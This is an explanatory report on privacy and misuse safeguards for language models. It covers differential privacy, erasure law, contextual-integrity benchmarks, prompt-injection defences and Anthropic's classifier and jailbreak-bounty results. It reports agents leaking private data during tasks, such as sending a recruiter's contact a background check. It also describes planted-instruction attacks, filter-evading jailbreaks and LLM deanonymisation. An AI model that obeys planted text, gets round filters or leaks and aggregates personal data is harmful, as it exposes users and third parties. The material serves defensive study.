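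A company that hosts a model can also compare each answer with an index of the training text and cut the answer off when a long run of words matches. This blocks exact copying even of passages that nobody marked as sensitive. However, a slightly altered copy gets through, and so does a phone number in a newly written sentence, because the matching run is too short. Ippolito and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper that preventing verbatim memorisation "gives a false sense of privacy". The filter can even help with membership inference, since a user who sees an answer cut off may conclude that the text was in the training data.

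### A limit that holds for every attack

Developers can measure how well these defences do against known attacks, but can't say how much a better attack would reveal. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn about one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. M is the training procedure, which makes some random choices, and S is any set of possible trained models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

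Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is close to zero, the procedure is almost equally likely to produce a given model with or without the record, so the model reveals very little about that record. The number δ is an allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails, and developers try to make it tiny.

Suppose ε is 2, δ is small enough to ignore, and someone suspects that a certain letter was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the odds that the letter was included by the ratio of the probabilities of getting that model with and without the letter. This ratio is at most e², or about 7.4. A suspicion of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which can rise to 7.4 to 1, or about 88%. A suspicion of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which can rise to 7.4 to 99, or about 7%. These are upper limits, and most attackers would learn less.

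The differential privacy guarantee still holds when the model is later changed without using the private data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule, known as post-processing, that no computation on a differentially private algorithm's output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Jailbreaks and further training on other data therefore can't weaken it, which makes differential privacy unusually well suited to open-weight models.

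### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. In ordinary training, each step averages the gradients from a batch of examples. An example's gradient is the change it would make to the model's weights. One unusual example can have a very large gradient and change the model a lot. DP-SGD makes each step as follows.

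First, the program picks a random batch and calculates the gradient gᵢ of every example separately. It then clips each one to a maximum length C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

If C is 1 and an email containing a rare name has a gradient of length 8, the program shrinks that gradient to an eighth of its size. A gradient shorter than 1 stays as it is. No example can now shift the sum by more than C, so the program knows how much noise it takes to hide any one of them. It adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the expected batch size B, and updates the weights θ:

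θ ← θ − (η / B) · (ḡ₁ + ḡ₂ + … + σC · z)

Here η is the step size, z contains one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise.

Every step still reveals a little about the examples in it. The last part of the method, called accounting, adds up these small leaks over the whole run. Summing a limit for each step would greatly overstate the total, so modern accounting tracks the probabilities more closely. It also lowers the estimate because batches are chosen at random, which leaves any given example out of most steps. Developers fix ε and δ in advance and choose the noise, the batch size and the number of steps to stay within them.

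The method works because common patterns survive the noise. If σ is 0.6, the noise in any one direction is typically around 0.6C, which can largely hide the contribution of a single example. But ten thousand examples that all push the weights the same way can add up to 10,000C. The program adds the same amount of noise whatever the batch size, so the noise distorts larger batches less, but larger batches need far more computation.

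### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train a language model from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the open-weight model, which has a billion parameters and was the largest of its kind when it came out. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as Gemma 2, in 100,000 steps averaging about 518,000 sequences each. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words.

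The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Likely continuations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

According to the VaultGemma team, the model is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of its gap with Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe, so privacy alone probably reduces performance less than the table suggests. VaultGemma falls furthest behind, proportionally, on trivia, which makes sense because DP-SGD can't distinguish an obscure fact that appears in a few documents from someone's private detail. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement also mentions that training is less stable and takes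 more computation.

In return, the model showed no detectable memorisation. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages. This test can't prove that the model memorised nothing, but the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy supports the same conclusion.

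Google does not appear to have released a successor by December 2026. Later work listed on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page includes private learning from federated data, which stays with its owners during training, and a framework for auditing unlearning.

A less demanding approach is to pretrain a model normally on public text and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on private data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a model that completes programmers' code. Choosing the public text well can make up for some of the damage from the noise that differential privacy adds. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), a better mixture of pretraining sources lowered a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by roughly 13% on private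 emails at ε = 1. The VaultGemma team objects that using differential privacy only in fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected and can give a false sense of security. Text on the public web also contains personal details, often posted by someone other than the person they describe.

### One person in many documents

A guarantee for one sequence is weaker for a person who appears in several. If k sequences contain the same detail, the limit on the change in the odds rises from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε equal to 2 and three sequences, the limit is e⁶, or about 403, and a 1% suspicion could rise to 80%. VaultGemma's training mixture included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. For seven copies the limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which rules out almost nothing. The actual leak may still be very small, as the memorisation test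 suggests, but the guarantee no longer ensures this.

One solution is to protect people instead of sequences, by grouping all the text from one user and limiting the influence of the whole group. This requires more noise or more users for the same result. The experiment on private emails did this with messages from the energy company Enron. The method protects what each person wrote, but not necessarily what others wrote about them. If twelve colleagues discuss a man's illness in their emails, that information is spread across twelve other people's data. The problem is worse on the open web, because nobody knows which pages concern the same person.

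### What a right to erasure can mean

Data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, however many documents contain it. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to delete this data in certain cases. The European Data Protection Board lists this right among the most frequently exercised under the GDPR.

A developer can delete a record from a stored dataset, although finding it may be difficult. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator, treats the model trained on that dataset separately. Data subjects' rights apply to a model only if it isn't anonymous, which CNIL considers generally true of large language models trained on public sources.

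The first difficulty is finding the data. CNIL accepts that a developer generally can't identify everything a model has memorised about a particular person. The developer may then ask the person for prompts that reveal it. Even an answer containing personal data doesn't prove that the model memorised it, since the model may have made it up or found it through a web search. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers could use this difficulty as a loophole to avoid requests altogether.

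If the developer finds the data, retraining the model without it is the surest remedy, but this is extremely expensive, and lawyers disagree on whether a person can demand it. Grasshoff and colleagues cite Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 gives people that right because only retraining is proven to guarantee removal. CNIL instead weighs the sensitivity of the data and the danger to the person against the cost. If a public figure asks to be removed from a model that correctly describes public offices, CNIL thinks the developer may in principle refuse. A private person whom a model falsely accuses of a crime would have a much stronger case.

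Developers can spread the cost of retraining over many requests by retraining periodically, as CNIL suggests according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Where even that is disproportionate, CNIL expects robust output filters, preferably general rules against producing personal data rather than just a list of blocked names. Filters hide the data but leave it in the model. Unlearning might eventually remove it, and the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) would accept unlearning as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if it can guarantee deletion. Current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, and they can create a new leak, because an attacker with access to the model before and after the change can sometimes recover what the developer removed by comparing the two versions.

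If differential privacy protected all of a person's data, there would be less reason to retrain a model to remove that data, because training without it would have been almost as likely to produce the same model. VaultGemma's guarantee covers only single sequences, and one person's data can span many.

Erasure is hardest once other companies have built on a model. Each fine-tuned version can inherit the memorised data, and Grasshoff and colleagues point out that companies usually know only their immediate suppliers and customers. The GDPR requires a developer to pass on an erasure request to those who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Both regulators therefore also encourage ways for people to object before a developer collects their data, such as opt-out lists. These could make later erasure unnecessary, but only for people who hear about them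 in time.

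## Can a model be taught how to handle personal information in use?

A model can leak personal information it handles in use, as well as information memorised from its training data. An assistant with access to someone's email, files and medical notes can't keep everything in them secret, because some tasks require sharing it. To book a hospital appointment, for example, it has to tell the hospital who the patient is. A fixed list of secrets doesn't solve the problem either. An assistant that guarded only card numbers and diagnoses would withhold the diagnosis from a doctor, but might tell the whole office about a colleague's job interview.

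### Privacy as appropriate flow

Most research on this problem starts from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a tax office may ask what someone earns, but colleagues in many workplaces don't. On this view, privacy and usefulness often don't conflict. A doctor can receive a patient's history, for instance, without violating the patient's privacy.

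*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things one has to know to judge a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

Suppose a hotel receptionist has epilepsy, and her assistant can read her medical notes and send messages for her.

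| Element | Message to a new neurologist | Message to her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient, through her assistant | The employee, through her assistant |
| Recipient | A doctor who will treat her | Her employer |
| Subject | The receptionist | The receptionist |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and medication | Diagnosis and medication |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | To explain a day's absence |

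The first message is appropriate, but the second is not, because the manager only needs to know that she will be away on Thursday. If she later asks to stop working nights because of her epilepsy and tells the assistant to explain why, the assistant may share the same diagnosis with the same manager, since only the terms of sharing it have changed.

### How often assistants share too much

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, one of the first tests of whether models respect such norms. In situations where people would have kept private information to themselves, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. *PrivacyLens* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives a model tools and a task such as writing an email. An agent based on GPT-4 leaked information in 25.68% of cases, although nobody was trying to extract it. When asked directly, models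 often judged correctly that a disclosure would be inappropriate, but then made the same disclosure while carrying out a task.

A model is more likely to leak personal information the longer it is used. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, Schneier (2026) reports the findings of CIMemories, a benchmark in which models remember over 100 facts about each invented user. As the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, the share of facts that GPT-5 disclosed inappropriately rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. The share reached 25.1% when the testers ran each prompt five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. Telling models to be careful about privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

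Newer agents still leak personal information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent built on GPT-6 Astra also sends the hiring manager a sensitive background check. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked information in the fewest tasks (32.5%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in the most (94.4%). All 12 agents completed over 93% of the tasks, so differences in basic competence don't explain the differences in leakage. The surrounding software also mattered, since Opus 5 leaked information in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in another framework, OpenClaw.

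These rates are far higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers worded the instructions to create opportunities for oversharing and kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked something. The differences between types of information are more informative. On average the agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They seem to decide what to share largely by how secret an item looks, which is the rule that contextual integrity was meant to replace.

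### Teaching a model to consider the context

Developers can start by asking the model to consider the context before it acts. One prompt, CI-CoT, has the model judge whether sharing each personal detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), this reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's leak rate on PrivacyLens from 37.3% to 25.3%. The prompt also made several models less helpful, because they withheld details that the task needed. A more structured prompt, PrivacyChecker, has the model identify the five elements of every information flow and then allow or block it. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. In a live test with three tools, OpenAI's o3 still leaked 16.7% of the time with PrivacyChecker, compared with 28.6% with a general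 privacy prompt.

CI-RL, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train the same kind of reasoning into the model. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, each with some details that the task requires and others that the model should withhold. The reward for an answer is

R = (required details included / all required details) − (restricted details included / all restricted details)

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose the receptionist's message to her manager must include the date of her absence and the name of the colleague covering for her, while her diagnosis and medication are restricted. A message with both required details and neither restricted one scores 1, and adding the diagnosis lowers the score to 0.5. A message with all four details scores 0, as does one with none, so the model gains nothing by withholding everything. For each request, the model writes several answers,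 and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

With only 590 training examples, CI-RL raised the share of test answers that included everything required and nothing restricted from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 37.5% to 50.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. The test had just 73 examples, written in the same way as the training data. PrivacyLens is a harder test because its tasks are longer and involve tools. Qwen2.5-7B's leak rate on it fell from 50.3% to 33.7% with no loss of helpfulness. Llama-3.1-8B's overall leak rate hardly changed, from 18.2% to 18.5%, but before training the model had rarely been helpful enough to leak much. Among its helpful answers, the leak rate fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

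The CI-RL reward matches keywords, so a message that mentions the receptionist's "seizures" might escape a penalty if the keyword is "epilepsy". It also relies on GPT-4 to determine what is appropriate. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue that people's judgments partly define what a privacy violation is, so training should start from those judgments. They had 599 people compare pairs of messages written by agents, mark what each message leaked or left out, and explain their choices.

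During training, a frozen copy of the starting model acts as the judge. It reads people's comments on two earlier answers to the same request, then compares the new answers with each other. Very short answers lose points, because otherwise the model could avoid leaks by saying almost nothing. Tamber and colleagues also tried a reward model that was trained on the human labels but had no access to the comments. The table gives results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, as percentages of answers.

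| Training | Leaks something | Omits something needed | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| CI-RL | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| Learned reward model | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 |
| Judge with human comments | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

Training with the learned reward model and training with the judge reduced leaks about equally, but only the judge did so without making the model omit more information. Two thirds of the judge-trained model's answers still had a fault. GPT-5.5, a much larger model without this training, gave faultless answers 63.2% of the time, and 70.7% with a prompt that stressed privacy. The test scenarios came from cases in which models had leaked information, so these figures also overstate how often models fail in everyday use.

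Human disagreement also limits what a model can be taught. When two people judged whether the same message leaked something sensitive, they agreed 78.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness, but some reflects real differences of opinion about what a manager or a sister-in-law ought to know. A model trained on the majority view will sometimes offend people who hold the minority one, unless it can also learn what its user prefers.

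Later training can undo this progress. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how seemingly harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness can make a model use remembered information too readily, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. As with refusals, a company that customises a model should retest how the model handles personal information.

### Detecting the attempt from inside the model

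All of these leaks happened without an attacker, but someone may also question an assistant deliberately to get information its owner wouldn't want them to have. For example, a caller to an insurance company might coax its assistant into disclosing a customer's diagnosis over a long, friendly conversation in which no single message looks suspicious.

NeuroFilter, which Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, first presented in January 2026, looks for such attempts in the model's activations, before the model writes its answer. For a single message, it computes

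s = a · w

Here a is the model's activations at one layer after it has processed the message, and the vector w is a direction learned from examples of legitimate and privacy-violating requests. The system refuses if s exceeds a threshold.

For a conversation, the method measures how each new message moves the activations, and adds up the movement along a second learned direction, v:

Cₜ = (a₁ − a₀) · v + (a₂ − a₁) · v + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) · v

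The intermediate terms cancel, leaving (aₜ − a₀) · v. The score therefore measures how far the whole conversation has moved the model towards a violation, regardless of the steps in between.

In a simulated insurance setting, NeuroFilter caught every attack conversation within three turns and wrongly flagged almost none of the legitimate ones. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier from Meta, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged all the legitimate conversations. A set of filters built from language models missed only 2.5% of attacks, but removed so much information that the assistant couldn't complete any legitimate tasks. NeuroFilter added only about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard, because it reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway.

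However, the test used only 80 conversations, half of them for training. Even if all 40 test conversations had been attacks, a detector with a perfect score could still have a true miss rate of about 7%. When Das and Fioretto tried other styles of attack with the original threshold, detection took up to seven turns, which may be too late if the assistant has already answered.

The method also needs separate training for each setting. The direction for insurance was almost at right angles to the one for an assistant that schedules appointments, and a detector trained on general harmfulness never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance requests. Contextual integrity would predict this, since the same question can be proper in one setting and improper in another. A company would need examples from every setting where its assistant works, and should retrain the detector whenever it fine-tunes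 the model. NeuroFilter also would not help with the leaks that Guo and colleagues measured, because it checks requests for bad intent and the recruiter in their example had none.

### When the user is the threat

A user can also use a model to infer personal details about people outside the conversation from their ordinary writing. Someone who complains about a particular tram line, mentions a school reunion and spells "colour" with a u has narrowed down their city, age and nationality without stating any of them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

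Guesses of this kind can be combined to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts identifying details from an anonymous person's posts, searches a large set of candidates for similar people, and reasons about the closest matches to rule out false ones. Earlier methods needed structured data such as film ratings, but this one works on raw text from any platform. An agent with internet access also identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interviews, with few false matches, where a human investigator would have needed hours per person. Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer assume that identifying them would take too much effort.

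The danger is greatest for people with a reason to hide, such as someone who has left a violent partner and posts in a support forum under another name. Once the account is linked to a real name, a model can gather the person's workplace, habits and relatives into a profile, though each item may already be public. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that cover the original details adequately cover what someone infers from them. Often they don't, because a person who agrees to let strangers in a forum read about her week has not agreed to let anyone work out her address.

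Developers' rules cover this. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, forbid profiling people, inferring sensitive attributes about them, and aggregating their private information without authorisation. A model can fairly easily refuse a direct request to unmask a critic, but the individual steps are much harder to refuse because each has legitimate uses. Literary and market researchers summarise what an author seems to care about, recruiters search for people with a given background, and historians ask whether two texts have the same author. A user can also ask each question in a separate conversation, or ask different companies' models, so that no single system receives the whole request.

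Das and Fioretto tested NeuroFilter on a related problem, in which an attacker splits a forbidden request into parts that look harmless. The requests covered many kinds of misuse, most of them unrelated to privacy. NeuroFilter's accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%, but it works only if all the parts arrive in one conversation. To catch requests split across several conversations, a provider would have to link a user's conversations over weeks, which means keeping a profile of the user.

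### Instructions planted by outsiders

Prompt injection lets an outsider obtain private data without talking to the assistant. The receptionist might ask her assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain a planted instruction to send her medical notes to a stranger. If the assistant complies, the stranger receives her diagnosis without her consent, and she may never find out.

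Assistants are vulnerable to this because they read everything as one sequence of tokens. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that models don't inherently distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted content. Post-training makes the problem worse in one respect, because it rewards models for following instructions wherever they appear.

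One response is to teach the model whose instructions to prioritize. In 2024 Eric Wallace and others at OpenAI proposed a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, while web pages, emails and tool outputs have the least authority. Developers write examples in which instructions from different levels conflict, and fine-tune the model to follow the higher one. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) credits this training with making models more robust to such conflicts. Other researchers add a signal to each token that indicates its level of authority, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the wording.

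Preference training can serve the same aim. Each example contains a user's request and a document with a planted instruction. The preferred answer carries out the request and ignores the planted instruction, and the rejected answer obeys it. Developers can then train the model on these examples with the same DPO loss used to train refusals. *SecAlign* (2024) did this and reduced the success rate of the tested injections to below 10%, including some injections far more sophisticated than those in its training data.

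Many models still handle conflicting instructions badly. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark in which open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. Adaptive attacks have also defeated defences that rely on training.

This is difficult partly because an assistant can't ignore every instruction in a document. If the receptionist says "fill in the form my landlord sent", she wants it to follow the directions on the form. It should enter her name and move-in date in the fields provided, but it should not follow an instruction at the bottom to send her bank statements to a new address. The assistant has to work out which of the form's instructions her request authorizes.

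### Limiting what the assistant can see and do

A model that obeys one planted instruction in a hundred may be acceptable for summarising product reviews, but it is much less acceptable for summarising someone's medical notes, because an attacker can easily send another hundred emails. Designers therefore also restrict the system around the model to limit the damage a mistaken or manipulated model can do.

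Developers can limit the information a model receives. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design, uses one model to select the data a task needs before a second model deals with outsiders. If the second model never receives a user's medical notes, no instruction can make it reveal them. The selection has to happen before the outsider's text arrives, because an instruction planted in that text could otherwise influence which data is selected.

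The same approach reduces accidental leaks. *HEAMS* (2026) tested assistants with different kinds of memory on 729 tasks. An assistant with the user's whole history in its prompt disclosed 50.8% of the details it should have withheld. In another system, MilaMem, adding a check on whether the task needed a remembered detail reduced this rate from 35.3% to 16.7%. It also reduced the share of appropriate details the system supplied, from 63.1% to 57.5%. The check still helped overall, raising the share of answers that were helpful and leaked nothing from 30.9% to 46.0%. That share was 29.1% for the assistant with the full history, lower than the 33.2% for an assistant with no memory.

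Designers can also limit what the assistant may do. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. If the assistant does send email, designers can restrict it to people the user already writes to and require the user's approval for anyone new. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when a prompt injection succeeds. The limits don't stop a leak through a permitted channel, such as a diagnosis in a message to the receptionist's manager. Approval works only if users read the messages, and someone who has to approve forty a day will probably stop reading them.

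## What do separate filters on inputs and outputs add?

Safeguards against misuse can act from outside the model, as limits on an assistant's permissions do. Developers add separate classifiers to a model that already refuses harmful requests. The classifiers read the user's requests, the model's answers, or both, and stop the exchange when they detect forbidden content.

A developer can retrain or replace a separate classifier without retraining the model it guards. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). A developer can also loosen safeguards that block too much. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology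 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

An attacker also has to defeat both the model's refusals and the filter with the same input. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the refusals 20% of the time and the filter 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets past both only 1% of the time. They probably aren't fully independent, because a disguise that fools one layer may fool the other. But a disguise can also confuse the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack designed to evade filters and to 32.3% under another.

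### From a written list to a trained classifier

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and developers can't wait for real attackers to supply them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn mostly from examples that language models write. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of allowed and forbidden content. In chemistry, for example, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and household products, and forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the classifier would refuse far more harmless questions.

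A model trained only to be helpful then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, which changes the wording but not the label. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless questions from contractors. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and run the process again.

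The input and output classifiers are two language models fine-tuned on this data. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a check at the end.

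### What the first version stopped

The prototype was too strict for normal use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden CBRN questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One had seemed to succeed, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

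Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needs ten such answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use this kind of calculation only as an illustration, and an attacker who can keep trying would do better.

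They also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With ordinary safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters.

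The researchers then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a longer list of allowed content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the attack success rate on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The starting figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader CBRN list, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

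In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question together spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Unlike a real attacker, participants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have updated them once it noticed an attack.

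### Judging the answer together with the question

Each classifier in this design checked only part of the conversation. Further testing found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request while the model is writing the answer.

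Researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old pair worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair.

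### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so developers can make that stage very sensitive.

Suppose the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs a third of a unit, and the small one passes on 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange is

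1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433

The total of 0.433 is less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 0.333 of that, or about 77%, so any large further saving has to come from a first stage that uses less compute.

Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

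### Reading the model's own activations

The cheapest first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations instead of its text, as NeuroFilter does. After t tokens, the probe calculates

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is a list of the activations from every layer of the model. W gives each activation a weight, and the constant b shifts the weighted total. Training sets both W and b. The function σ turns the result into pₜ, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

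Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about laboratory ventilation, and only one of them goes on to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, since half of the conversations that begin this way are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token t by

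wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

The score zₜ is W · ψₜ + b averaged over the latest 16 tokens, so one odd token can't raise an alarm. The sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without much penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

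On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe did almost as well as the larger classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The system scores those exchanges by adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's.

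### How the designs compare

Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

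| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation (old design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the exchange classifier were as easy to break as the old design, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about one time in four. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a gap that large between them and the old design slightly less than one time in twenty. The comparison is also uncertain because Anthropic changed the bounty rules and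 some of the questions between rounds, and the designs guarded different models.

The final design refused about a third less often than the old design in the table, but more often than the two intermediate designs. Anthropic describes the final design's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the earlier figure came from a small sample and a different list of forbidden content.

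### Filters at the leading companies in 2026

A filter can pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When the safeguards on Fable 5 detect a restricted topic, Claude Opus 4.8 answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the rate at launch as under 5% of sessions and acknowledges that some of the redirected requests would be harmless. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

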